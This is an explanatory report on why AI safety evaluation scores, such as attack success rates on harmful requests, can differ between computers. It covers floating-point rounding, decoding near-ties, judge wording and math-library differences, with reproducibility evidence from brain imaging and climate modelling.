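# Do AI safety evaluation results reproduce on different computers? Evidence from scientific computing and language-model inference

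## What it means for a safety evaluation to reproduce

A safety evaluation of a large language model (LLM) tests whether the model does, or can do, something harmful, such as complying with a dangerous request. Developers run these tests on their own models, and third-party evaluators, who do not work for the developer, run them too. A second tester running the same test on the same model may not get the same answer, as people who rely on the results tend to assume they would, because computers round most of the numbers they calculate with, and different processors and programs round in different places.

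Suppose two evaluators download the same checkpoint, a fixed, saved set of a model's weights. Each uses the same test code to send the model the same 400 harmful requests. The first counts 48 harmful answers and reports an attack success rate (the share of adversarial prompts that get a harmful answer) of 12 percent. The second counts 51 and reports 12.75 percent. Neither has made a mistake. Their setups differ only in the inference stack, which consists of the inference engine that loads the weights and generates text, its libraries, the drivers and the hardware.

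Two evaluators' scores can differ for reasons other than rounding. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described a pilot in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, their results first differed by more than 5 percentage points. The institutes had listed hardware and cloud hosting among the factors that might affect results, but when they shared code and read the transcripts together, they traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the text and in their limits on answer length. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent, compared with 96.4 percent for the United States and 94.8 percent for Britain.

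### One test item from prompt to verdict

Following one of the 400 requests shows where the computer can affect the result. The engine first wraps the request in the model's chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's words from the model's. A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with an integer. These steps require no rounding, so if two evaluators get different integers, they have used different files or settings.

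The model next turns the integers into long lists of numbers and combines these with its weights, layer after layer, until it has a score for every token in its vocabulary. Because the computer rounds during these calculations, the scores depend on the number format and on the order in which the processor adds. They can also depend on the math library that computes functions such as exponentials, on whether the chip rounds once or twice when it multiplies and adds, and on how many other requests the server handles in the same batch.

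A selection rule uses the scores to pick one token. The engine appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token, until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches the length limit. If two machines pick the same token at every step, their answers are identical, even if the scores differ in their last digits. Once they pick different tokens, they continue from different texts, and their later scores can differ by far more than rounding alone would produce.

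A judge then labels the answer harmful or not harmful. Some judges are people, some are programs that look for refusal phrases, and many are language models. A judge model has its own inference stack, so rounding can affect the result a second time. Automatic judges can also mistake a change of wording for a change of behaviour. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, ran the same prompts in batches of different sizes and reviewed 63 apparent changes by hand. Only 17 were genuine, and the others were scoring artifacts, such as a refusal phrased differently.

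### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store fractional numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation in which a fixed number of significant digits is multiplied by a power of two. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a decimal example of the rounding this causes. With three significant digits, 1230 plus 23.4 makes 1250, because the format has no room for the last two digits of the exact sum, 1253.4.

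Language models mostly run in short number formats, which save memory and time. BF16, a common choice, keeps 8 significant binary digits, while FP16 keeps 11 and FP32 keeps 24. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/128 apart, and the spacing doubles at each power of two. Between 256 and 512 the spacing is 2, so BF16 can represent 256 and 258 but not 257.

Now add 256, 1 and 1 in BF16. Working from the left, 256 + 1 is 257, exactly halfway between two available numbers. The usual rule for such ties selects the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0, which is 256. Adding the second 1 repeats the step and gives 256 again. If the two 1s come first, they make 2, and 256 + 2 is 258, which BF16 holds exactly:

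(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Floating-point addition, unlike exact addition, is not associative, so the total can depend on how the terms are grouped. Longer formats reduce this effect but don't eliminate it. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two sums. The first adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. In BF16 the total is about 1.008 if the two small numbers are added first and 1 otherwise, while in FP32 both orders give the same bits. The second adds 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, and even in FP32 the totals for different orders differ in their last digits.

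Each score in a language model rests on sums of thousands of products, which processors split into parts to compute in parallel. The split depends on the chip, the software and the size of the workload, and there is no single correct one. Because computers round as they add, changing the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines shuffled and summed a list of eight numbers 10,000 times and found 102 different totals, although the exact sum is zero. But rounding is deterministic, so the same operations in the same order on the same inputs produce the same bits.

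### Greedy decoding, sampling and near-ties

The simplest selection rule is greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, which always takes the token with the highest score. Evaluators like it because it seems to remove randomness. Rounding can still change which token it picks if the gap between the two highest scores is small enough.

Two candidate tokens have scores *s*₁ and *s*₂, and the first leads by a gap *g* = *s*₁ − *s*₂. On a second machine, different rounding changes the scores by *e*₁ and *e*₂. The second token is chosen instead if *e*₂ − *e*₁ is greater than *g*. With a gap of 0.10, a rise of 0.06 in both scores doesn't affect the choice, but a fall of 0.06 in the first and a rise of 0.06 in the second reverses it. A near-tie is a step at which the scores are so close that rounding can change which token is chosen.

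Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in BF16 where the model's most likely word changed between two runs of the same question. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the second, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. The ratio of two probabilities determines the difference between their underlying scores, so the scores moved by about 0.125 relative to each other. This matches the spacing of BF16 numbers between 16 and 32, so a change in the last digit of a score in that range would have been enough to cause the shift.

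Some near-ties matter much more than others. Thinking Machines asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". By 1,000 tokens, there were 80 different texts. The choice between those two birthplaces wouldn't affect a judge's verdict. But a near-tie at the start of an answer to a dangerous request, between a word that opens a refusal and one that opens a set of instructions, could change the verdict. A flip is a change of verdict on one test item between two runs.

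Many evaluators use sampling instead. The engine converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random in proportion to them, and the temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. Two sampled runs will normally differ unless the evaluators fix the seed, the number that starts the random generator. Even with the same seed, the text can still differ. Each draw can be treated as a point between 0 and 1, where "know" occupies the first stretch of the line and "have" the next. With the probabilities that Yuan and colleagues recorded, the border between the words is at 0.4975 in one run and 0.4664 in the other. About 3 in 100 draws would land between those two points and yield different words, whereas under greedy decoding the words differ every time. Sampling therefore reduces the effect of a near-tie on any single choice, but it adds random variation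 that the evaluator has to average out over many runs.

### Repeatable, replicable and reproducible

Other sciences that depend on computers have had to define what counts as getting the same result. In *Replicability of the EC-Earth3 Earth system model*, Massonnet, Ménégoz and colleagues (2020) examined whether a European climate model gives the same climate on different supercomputers. They took their terms from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society for computer science. A result is repeatable if the same experimenter can obtain it again, within the stated precision, under the same conditions. It is replicable if different experimenters can do so under the same conditions, and reproducible if different experimenters can do so under different conditions.

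ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) has since swapped the last two terms to match usage outside computing. A different team now *reproduces* a result if it uses the original team's materials and *replicates* it if it uses materials developed independently. Massonnet and colleagues use "replicability" for running the same model code with the same inputs on another computer, which is now closer to reproducibility. The two evaluators, who share a checkpoint and test code, are likewise trying to reproduce a result.

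The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It similarly defines reproducibility as the ability to obtain "consistent model evaluation results" from the same data, techniques, code and evaluation conditions. One way to demonstrate it, according to the Code, is to give the EU's AI Office adequate documentation of the computational environment.

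"Consistent" is open to interpretation, and so is ACM's "stated precision" unless someone specifies the precision. Massonnet and colleagues set a specific standard for climate models. Results from two computers cannot always match bit for bit, so they asked that the results be at least statistically indistinguishable.

### Four levels of agreement

For a safety evaluation, the precision can sit at any of four levels.

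| Level | Two runs agree if they share | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | every token score, down to the last binary digit | nothing in the calculation's results |
| Text | every token of every answer | the last digits of the scores |
| Item verdicts | the verdict on each request | the wording of the answers |
| Scores | the overall rate, within a stated margin | which requests get a harmful answer |

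The strictest level in the table is called bitwise identity, and the loosest is called statistical equivalence. Agreement at a stricter level can carry over to looser levels, but not the reverse. Identical bits give identical text if the selection rule and any random draws are also the same, and identical text gives identical verdicts if the judge is consistent. Equal scores, however, can hide many flips. The three extra harmful answers that the second evaluator counted could come from three flips, or from eleven, with seven requests moving from refusal to compliance and four moving the other way. Kadadekar's pooled results for 15 models include 159 flips from compliance to refusal and 81 in the opposite direction, but a count of harmful answers would show only the difference of 78.

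The level that matters depends on how the result will be used. An auditor replaying an incident has one logged conversation and wants to know whether the model produced it, and why. The replay therefore has to produce identical text, and the surest way to get that is with identical bits. Without identical bits, a replay that produces different text, even a refusal, does not show that the log is false. In the Feynman test, the most common of the 80 texts appeared only 78 times in 1,000, so an auditor who had that text in the log and ran the prompt once more would have had about an 8 percent chance of seeing it again.

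A regulator who compares a score with a threshold needs results from different machines to agree only closely enough to keep the score on the same side of the threshold. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a Chinese national standard, requires at least 90 percent of the outputs sampled from a generative AI model to be free of 31 listed kinds of risk. If a tester samples 1,000 outputs and finds 950 clean ones, as many as 50 of those could fail on a second machine and the model would still pass. If the tester finds exactly 900, one more failure would change the decision. The tester therefore can't know how closely the results must agree until the test has run. The European Code raises the same difficulty. One of its conditions for treating a new model as no riskier than an older reference model is that the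 new model's benchmark scores are no higher, "within a negligible margin of error". Developers must also allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and other uncertainty, but the condition doesn't give a figure for either margin.

Whether a ranking of models reproduces depends on how far apart neighbouring models score, and the judge can affect this more than the computer's arithmetic. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one set of answers from six models to 400 harmful requests and had a single judge model grade them under twelve differently worded instructions. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent for the same answers. It still ranked as the least safe model under all twelve wordings because the other models' rates were far enough below its own. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6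 had closer rates, and their order changed with the wording. Researchers who want their rankings to agree should therefore settle the judge's instructions before they address rounding differences.

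## What arithmetic standards fix and what they leave to the platform

Ordinary processors almost always agree on the result of a single addition or multiplication. When a program gives different results on different computers, it is usually because the computers performed different operations, or the same operations in a different order.

The agreement comes from IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic that all major processors follow. Under the current version (IEEE, 2019), the result of a standard operation depends only on the input values, the sequence of operations and the number format of the result. The central rule is correct rounding, which means a processor must return the number it would get by computing the exact answer and then rounding it once. Each exact answer has only one correct rounding, so two processors that follow the rule must return the same number.

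*The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* (Monniaux, 2008) explains that the original IEEE standard required correct rounding for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root. The standard now also requires it for the fused multiply-add (FMA), an instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third with a single rounding at the end. It only recommends correct rounding for functions such as exp, log and cos. The exact value of exp(x) usually has infinitely many digits, and it can lie so close to the midpoint between two representable numbers that a library needs many extra digits to decide which way to round. The standard also lists reductions, such as the sum of a list, as recommended operations. Each addition in a long sum must round correctly, but the standard doesn't specify the order of the additions.

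Programming languages leave more of the arithmetic unspecified. *Reproducible floating-point results* is a 2025 proposal to the C++ standards committee for functions that would give the same answer everywhere. It points out that C++ lets whoever writes the compiler, the program that translates source code into processor instructions, decide how accurate floating-point operations are. The C standard's annex on IEEE 754 does not require correct rounding for the mathematical functions. A program can therefore give different results on two machines that both comply with IEEE 754.

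### Math libraries and their versions

Most programs get exp, log and cos from a math library. On most Linux systems this is part of the GNU C Library, which comes with the operating system. The manual page *Errors in Math Functions* says that correct rounding is not a goal for most of these functions, and that the library's tests flag only errors above 9 ulp. An ulp, or unit in the last place, is the distance between neighbouring numbers in the format. A correctly rounded result is within half an ulp of the exact value.

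*Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision* (Gladman, Innocente and colleagues, 2025) measured the errors of 13 libraries. It tested FP32 functions of one variable on every possible input, about 4.3 billion numbers. The table shows the largest error found for three functions, in ulps. The figures for GNU version 2.40 come from the paper's 2024 edition.

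| Library | exp | tanh | cos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNU 2.40 | 0.502 | 2.19 | 0.561 |
| GNU 2.42 | 0.502 | 0.500 | 0.561 |
| Musl 1.2.5 | 0.502 | 2.19 | 0.501 |
| LLVM 20.1.8 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Microsoft 2022 | 0.501 | 1.27 | 0.530 |
| Apple 15.3.2 | 0.514 | 0.817 | 0.846 |
| Nvidia CUDA 12.8 | 1.94 | 1.82 | 1.52 |

A largest error of 0.502 ulp is almost as good as correct rounding. The library can return the wrong one of the two floating-point numbers nearest the exact value only if that value lies within 0.002 ulp of their midpoint, which should happen for at most about 4 inputs in 1,000. Nvidia's exp, with a largest error of 1.94 ulp, can return a number that is neither of the two nearest.

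In the two GNU rows, the library's tanh goes from a largest error of 2.19 ulp to correct rounding within two versions. Upgrading the operating system could therefore change the last digits of a program's results even if nobody had edited the program. Gladman and colleagues link differences between libraries to missed collisions at the Large Hadron Collider and to irreproducible results in brain imaging.

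Most of these errors are tiny, but unusual inputs can produce large ones. Some implementations are imprecise when they subtract multiples of 2π before calculating a sine. To expose this, Monniaux computed the sine of 14885392687, which is very close to a multiple of π. The sine instruction built into the Pentium 4 gave about 1.671 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the GNU library on a 64-bit system gave 1.4798 × 10⁻¹⁰, a difference of more than 11 percent.

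Math libraries' results are slowly converging, because any two libraries that round correctly must return the same result for every input. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported in February that at least one library now rounds correctly in double precision for every one-variable function in the C99 standard except atan, cosh, sinh and tanh. In August, Zimmermann added that Intel's library offers some functions in two versions, such as the default log and a correctly rounded cr_log. Programmers have to request the correctly rounded version explicitly.

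### One rounding or two

A fused multiply-add (FMA) instruction can change a result even though it follows the standard exactly. Suppose a computer with three significant decimal digits calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. With separate multiply and subtract instructions, the computer rounds the product to 1.02 before subtracting and gets 0. With an FMA, it rounds only after subtracting and gets 0.0001.

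Two roundings: 1.0201 becomes 1.02, and 1.02 − 1.02 = 0

One rounding: 1.0201 − 1.02 = 0.0001

Compilers often replace a separate multiplication and addition with one FMA, which is called contraction. *Consistency of Floating-Point Results using the Intel® Compiler* (Corden and Kreitzer, 2018) describes it as a common reason why results differ from those on older processors, which lack the instruction. The two versions may differ in the last bit if all the terms are positive, and can differ by much more if the terms nearly cancel, as in the example. *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Goldberg, 1991) uses the term catastrophic cancellation for a subtraction that removes the accurate leading digits and leaves mainly rounding error.

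A short program in the C++ proposal shows the effect. One step calculates 10 × 0.57 − 7 × 0.8 in FP32, which should give 0.1. The program printed 0.0999999 when compiled with Clang, but 0.1 when Clang compiled it for Intel's Skylake processors, which have FMA. With Nvidia's compiler, it printed 0.0999997. The proposal attributes the differences to optimisations in general, but contraction is enough to explain them. Rounding both products gives 0.0999999, leaving only the first unrounded gives 0.1, and leaving only the second unrounded gives 0.0999997. FP32 cannot store 0.57 or 0.8 exactly, and exact arithmetic on the numbers it does store gives 0.0999998, which none of the three versions printed.

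Older PCs had the opposite problem, an extra rounding. Their x87 floating-point unit rounded each result to 64 significant binary digits, and programs rounded it again, to 53 digits, when they stored it in memory as a double-precision number. Rounding twice can give a different answer from rounding once. In decimal, 2.349 rounded directly to two digits is 2.3, but rounding first to three digits gives 2.35, a tie that then rounds to the even digit, giving 2.4.

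The timing of the second rounding depended on how the compiler used the processor's registers, so inserting a print statement could change a calculation's result, as Monniaux shows. Monniaux also describes a bug report from a user of the programming language Objective Caml, whose program gave slightly different results in its two compiled forms on the same Macintosh. One form used x87 and the other used the newer SSE unit, which rounds directly to the requested format. Compilers for 64-bit PCs use SSE by default, so x87 now matters mainly for old or embedded software.

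### Vector width, threads and the order of a sum

A vector instruction applies one operation to several numbers at once. To sum a list with vectors, a program keeps several partial sums and combines them at the end. For eight numbers, a simple loop and a loop with four partial sums group the terms differently:

One at a time: ((((((x₁ + x₂) + x₃) + x₄) + x₅) + x₆) + x₇) + x₈

Four partial sums: (x₁ + x₅) + (x₂ + x₆) + (x₃ + x₇) + (x₄ + x₈)

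SSE instructions handle four FP32 numbers at a time, AVX2 instructions eight and AVX-512 instructions sixteen. A program that uses the widest vectors available will therefore group a sum differently on processors with different vector widths. A program can also divide a sum among threads, which are parts of the program that run at the same time on separate processor cores. Running it with 16 threads instead of 8 then changes how the numbers are grouped.

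Even fixing the number of threads doesn't always fix the order of addition. Corden and Kreitzer note that OpenMP, a widely used system for multithreaded programs, does not specify the order in which threads combine their partial sums, so it may vary from run to run. A similar problem occurs in climate models when many processes send their results to a single process. Massonnet and colleagues explain that a program that adds the results as they arrive can produce a different total if one message is late.

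A program running on a single thread can also produce different results from one run to the next. Corden and Kreitzer describe a case in which the weather model WRF gave slightly different results when the same program was rerun on the same data and processor. Events outside the program had changed the starting address of a block of memory, so the vector instructions in a loop processed different terms and the order of the additions changed.

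### How large the error of a sum can be

A standard bound limits how much the order of additions can matter. Let u be the largest relative error that one rounding can cause. Each addition then multiplies the exact result by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u. In a sum of n terms, no term passes through more than n − 1 additions, so its contribution can be off by a factor of at most (1 + u)ⁿ⁻¹. This is roughly 1 + (n − 1)u as long as (n − 1)u is small. Adding up the errors for all the terms gives, to first order:

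|error| ≤ (n − 1) · u · Σ|xᵢ|

The last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the terms. The bound holds for every order of addition, so the totals from two different orders can differ by at most twice the bound. The table gives the bound for 4,096 terms, a realistic length for a sum in a language model. FP64 is the double-precision format, with 53 significant binary digits.

| Format | u | (n − 1) · u for 4,096 terms |
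|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 2⁻⁵³, about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| FP32 | 2⁻²⁴, about 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00024 |
| BF16 | 2⁻⁸, about 0.0039 | 16 |

If all the terms are positive, an FP32 sum is accurate to within 0.024 percent. The BF16 bound is useless because it allows an error of 16 times Σ|xᵢ|, while a program that always returned 0 would be wrong by at most Σ|xᵢ|. The first-order approximation also fails for BF16 because (n − 1)u is too large.

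The bound describes the worst case, but BF16 sums can also have large errors in practice. Adding 4,096 ones from left to right in BF16 gives 256, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256 and the remaining 3,840 ones have no effect. If the program instead adds the ones in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, it gets exactly 4,096. Each term then passes through only 12 additions, so the bound falls to 12u, or about 5 percent.

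For this reason, programs that multiply BF16 matrices usually add up the products in FP32, as do tensor cores, the matrix units of Nvidia's graphics processors. The product of two BF16 numbers has at most 16 significant binary digits, so FP32 can hold it exactly unless it is extremely large or small. The program then rounds the total to BF16 once, which adds a relative error of at most 0.0039.

FP32 accumulation makes disagreements rarer but doesn't rule them out. Suppose two machines add the same products in different orders and get 256.99997 and 257.00003, which are two FP32 steps apart. BF16 has no numbers between 256 and 258, so the first total rounds to 256 and the second to 258. Cancellation can also increase the relative error. If the terms add up to 1 but their absolute values add up to 100, the FP32 bound allows an error of 0.024, which is 2.4 percent of the total and larger than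 the error the final rounding to BF16 can cause.

### Compiler switches and very small numbers

Compilers can also reorder a calculation to save time. In an application that Corden and Kreitzer examined, the source code contained the sum A + B + TOL inside a loop, where TOL was a tiny positive number that kept the result above zero. B and TOL stayed the same throughout the loop, so the compiler added them once in advance. With three significant digits, A = 100, B = −100 and TOL = 0.01, the two orders give:

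(100 − 100) + 0.01 = 0.01

100 + (−100 + 0.01) = 0

In the second line, −99.99 rounds to −100 and the safeguard disappears. Intel's compiler allowed such reordering by default. Monniaux found that a test version of the GNU compiler vectorised a simple summing loop only with a switch such as -ffast-math, while Intel's did so without one. Compiling the same source code with different compilers, and no special switches, may therefore produce programs that add in different orders.

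Developers can forbid reordering, but this makes programs slower. On a standard set of floating-point benchmarks, Corden and Kreitzer measured an average slowdown of about 9 percent with Intel's "precise" setting and 12 percent with its "consistent" setting. The "precise" setting still permits FMA contraction, which "consistent" turns off. According to the C++ proposal, no switch in Clang, GCC or Microsoft's compiler explicitly promises reproducible results, although each compiler has switches that address parts of the problem.

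Another compiler setting affects numbers very close to zero. Below about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, FP32 numbers have fewer significant digits, and many processors handle them slowly. A program can set the processor to replace them with zero, which Intel's compiler did by default when it optimised code. Monniaux points out that two different numbers can then have a difference of exactly zero, so a program may divide by zero when it divides by x − y, even after checking that x and y differ. Replacing these numbers with zero is unlikely to change an ordinary sum in a language model, because adding such a tiny number to a total of normal size has no effect anyway.

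### What a container image holds fixed

Researchers often try to avoid these differences by distributing a container image, a file that packages a program with its libraries and most of the operating system's files. A computer that runs the image uses its own processor and operating-system core, but it takes the math library from the image. Containers therefore remove many differences that people attribute to "the operating system". The choice of base image still matters, because images built on Alpine Linux, a popular small system, use the Musl library, whose tanh differs from the current GNU version.

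The processor can still change the results of a program inside the image. Gladman and colleagues give two reasons. First, the GNU and Intel libraries contain several versions of some functions and select one at run time to suit the processor, for example a version that uses FMA. Second, a few instructions give different results on different brands of chip. Intel and AMD processors, for instance, differently implement the instructions that quickly approximate 1/x and 1/√x. For four functions in double precision, Intel's library was more accurate on AMD processors than on Intel's own, and Gladman and colleagues suspect that the 1/√x instruction is the cause. In their tests, however, Nvidia's library gave identical results on a Grace-Hopper system and a GTX 1060, a much older graphics card.

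| Source of difference | What determines it | Does the image fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Math-library version | Operating-system distribution | Yes |
| FMA contraction, x87 or SSE, reordering | Compiler and its switches | Yes, if the image contains the compiled program |
| Flushing to zero | Compiler switch or program | Yes, under the same condition |
| Vector width | Compiler, or library at run time | Only if the compiler determines it |
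| Number of threads | Program settings and available cores | Only if the settings specify a number |
| Choice of library code at run time | Library and processor | No |
| Approximate 1/x and 1/√x | Processor | No |

*Reproducibility*, a page in the manual for the statistical modelling program Stan, guarantees exactly the same results only with the same program and library versions, operating system, compiler, compiler switches, settings and hardware, including the motherboard and memory. A container image can supply most of this software, but the hardware and the core of the operating system come from the computer that runs it.

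In *Accurate simulation of operating system updates in neuroimaging using Monte-Carlo arithmetic*, Salari, Chatelain and colleagues (2021) ran one brain-imaging program in three container images with GNU library versions 2.17, 2.28 and 2.31. The results differed between images, even though the computers all had the same model of processor and the program used no random numbers. Salari and colleagues object that containers "only mask" this instability, which will return when someone installs a security update or changes how the program runs in parallel. They prefer to treat each result as one draw from a range of equally valid results, and to measure that range.

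How much this objection matters depends on the purpose of the run. An auditor who needs to reproduce one logged answer needs the original image, and it doesn't matter that another image would give a different answer. The objection matters more to an evaluator who reports an attack success rate as a property of the model. If two testers get the same rate from the same image, they have shown that the calculation is repeatable, but they would have to change the image or the processor to find out whether the rate depends on rounding.

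## Experiments in brain imaging, climate science and chemistry

Brain-imaging researchers have for years compared results from the same analysis on different computers, first by changing the operating system and later by changing the processor. Climate scientists have made similar comparisons between supercomputers. Both fields rely on long calculations that should give the same answer every time, so researchers can check whether a difference in the last digit changes a conclusion.

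### The same program files on two Linux systems

Glatard, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Reproducibility of neuroimaging analyses across operating systems*, ran the same compiled programs on two computing clusters with Intel Xeon processors. One cluster ran CentOS 5.10 with version 2.5 of the GNU C Library, released in 2006. The other ran Fedora 20 with version 2.18, released in 2013. Many of the programs loaded their mathematical functions from the operating system, so the same compiled program used a newer math library on the second cluster.

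The main test used magnetic resonance (MRI) scans of 150 people. A scan divides the head into small cubes called voxels. FSL, a widely used software package, first removes everything that is not brain. It can then label each voxel as grey matter, white matter or fluid, and outline 15 structures deep in the brain, such as the amygdala. To compare two outlines, Glatard and colleagues used the Dice coefficient:

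Dice = 2 × (voxels in both outlines) / (voxels in the first + voxels in the second)

Identical outlines score 1 and outlines with no overlap score 0. If two 1,000-voxel outlines share 590 voxels, the coefficient is 0.59.

| Task | Agreement between the two systems |
|---|---|
| Removing non-brain tissue | Identical for all 150 people |
| Labelling grey matter, white matter and fluid | Slightly different for all 150 people, average Dice about 0.9997 |
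| Outlining 15 deep structures | 286 of 2,250 outlines identical (12.7 percent), lowest Dice 0.59 |
| Finding activity patterns in functional scans | Different for 12 of 37 people |

The tissue labels differed in about 3 voxels in 10,000, mostly at the borders between tissues, which is too small a difference to affect most studies. The outlines of the deep structures also usually agreed well, with most coefficients above 0.9, but the worst disagreements were large enough to matter when measuring the size of one person's amygdala. The lowest coefficients came from small structures, where a few misplaced voxels make up a larger share of the total.

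### From the last digit to a different loop count

To find the cause, Glatard and colleagues recorded each call the programs made to the math library, with its input and output, and compared the records from the two systems line by line. If a function received the same input on both systems but returned different outputs, the libraries differed. If the inputs already differed, an earlier difference had carried forward. If the records listed different functions on the same line, the programs were no longer carrying out the same steps.

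For the tissue labels, they recorded the first 22 million calls for one person's scan. The first discrepancy came after 1.5 million calls, in expf, the FP32 version of the exponential function. Camarasu-Pop, in *Lessons learnt with ReproVIP*, gives the numbers. For an input of about 1.5405185, the two libraries returned:

Version 2.5: 4.66700935

Version 2.18: 4.66700983

These are neighbouring FP32 numbers. The exact value, about 4.66700959207, is only about 0.00003 ulp above their midpoint. The newer library rounded it correctly and the older one did not. After 19.2 million calls, the discrepancies had spread to the inputs of later calls. But both systems called the same functions in the same order to the end of the record, and the final labels barely differed.

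The record for the deep structures contained 53 million calls, and the first 43 million matched exactly. Then cosf, the FP32 cosine, returned neighbouring numbers on the two systems. Soon afterwards, the inputs to floorf and ceilf, which round a number down or up to a whole number, also differed. At 43.9 million calls, the two systems began calling different functions. Glatard and colleagues found in the source code that a few loops use floorf and ceilf to set where they start or end, which they consider a plausible explanation for the different calls.

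Suppose one system calculates 12 and the other calculates 11.999999, the next FP32 number below 12. Rounding down gives 12 on the first system and 11 on the second, so a loop that uses the rounded number as its limit runs one more time on the first system. The two runs then process different data, and their results can differ by far more than one unit in the last place.

Glatard and colleagues conclude that small differences accumulate in long pipelines, the chains of programs that turn raw scans into results. Their records suggest that length alone is not enough, since 43 million calls produced no discrepancy. A long calculation also has more points where a tiny difference can push a number across a threshold and change what the program does next. *File-based localization of numerical perturbations in data analysis pipelines* (2020) describes brain-imaging analyses with many such points,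 since they are made up of hundreds of processes, often from several software packages. A language model reaches a similar point each time it chooses a token.

### When the differences reach a study's findings

The functional scans showed a similar chain of events. These scans record a series of images of the brain at rest. One program corrects for head movement by aligning the images with one another, and then an FSL program called MELODIC separates the signal into components, each a pattern of activity across the brain. The two systems produced identical corrected images and components for 25 of the 37 people, while for the other 12 both differed.

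The movement corrections were very similar, differing by less than 0.00001 mm in position and less than 0.096 degrees in rotation. The correction step caused less than a fifth of the total difference at the end of pre-processing. Spatial smoothing then reduced the difference, but a later step that rescales image brightness greatly enlarged it. The initial size of a discrepancy is therefore a poor predictor of its final size.

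MELODIC also uses random numbers, and by default it takes a new seed from the clock for each run. With this setting, two runs on one cluster differed about as much as two runs on different clusters. A researcher who accepts the variation between seeds might reasonably accept the variation between systems as well. But the number of components to extract, which MELODIC can set automatically, changed between clusters for two people, from 47 to 48 and from 55 to 57. It never changed between runs on the same cluster, where only the seed differed.

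Averaging over many people did not always remove the effect of the system. Glatard and colleagues used a package called CIVET to measure the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, in 146 people. The average thickness differed significantly between the two systems in two regions, although neither difference survived a stricter threshold. Averaging reduces random errors, but a math library makes the same error every time it receives the same input. If these errors tend to push the measured thickness in one direction, a larger sample will make the bias easier to detect without making it smaller.

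A second package, FreeSurfer, mostly has the math library built into its program files. Changing the operating system changed the results for only 6 of the 146 people and caused no significant difference in any region. Switching between two official builds of the same FreeSurfer version, which had different built-in libraries and probably used different compilers, did cause a significant difference in one region of the left frontal lobe.

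Earlier researchers had seen the reverse. According to Glatard and colleagues, Krefting and colleagues reported in 2011 that two builds of FreeSurfer agreed with each other, but that a single build gave different results on different operating systems. Gronenschild and colleagues (2012) found that FreeSurfer's measurements of brain volumes and cortical thickness depended on its version, the type of workstation and the version of the Mac operating system (10.5 or 10.6). Most of these older FreeSurfer programs loaded their math library from the operating system. In both periods, then, results tended to change when the math library did, whether it came with the operating system or with the program.

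### Simulating a system update with random noise

A research group that wants to know how sensitive its program is to updates cannot easily install every past and future version of Linux. Monte Carlo arithmetic, a method that Douglass Stott Parker described in 1997, offers a substitute. It adds a small random error to the numbers in a calculation, runs the whole program several times and measures how much the results vary. For a number x, the method uses:

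inexact(x) = x + 2^(e − t) · ξ

Here e is the exponent of x in floating-point form, ξ is a random number between −1/2 and 1/2, and t is the virtual precision. The noise affects roughly the t-th significant binary digit and everything after it. Setting t to the number of significant digits in the format imitates ordinary rounding error, and a smaller t imitates a less precise computer.

Salari and colleagues applied this noise to the results of functions in the GNU math library and called the altered library "fuzzy libmath". They did not add noise to the calculations inside each function, because many of these work only with exact, predictable arithmetic. Linux can load a substitute library when a program starts, so they did not have to change or recompile the imaging programs. The noise increased the average run time from 69 to 93 minutes.

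The study tested the first stage of the standard pipeline of the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans. It processed scans of 20 people three times with noise, then compared the resulting variation with the variation among the three Linux versions described earlier. For 15 of the 20 people, a statistical test found no difference between the two distributions of precision across the image. The noise also affected the same places as the real updates, mainly the border between brain and skull and the gaps between the lobes. With only three runs per person in each condition, the test could have missed moderate differences, but the maps support the idea that updates change results mainly through the math library.

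To express precision, Salari and colleagues used the number of significant bits:

s = −log₂ |σ / μ|

where μ is the mean of a voxel's brightness over the runs and σ is its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, s is 1, and each further halving adds 1. The average was 7.76 bits out of the 24 that FP32 offers. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a percent of the mean, or a little over two reliable decimal digits.

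Images of different people were still easy to tell apart. Differences between people were on average about 13 times as large as differences between runs for the same person, and a program that grouped the images by similarity kept each person's images together. Salari and colleagues find this reassuring but warn that the result may not hold in other pipelines, since a factor of 13 is not a large margin.

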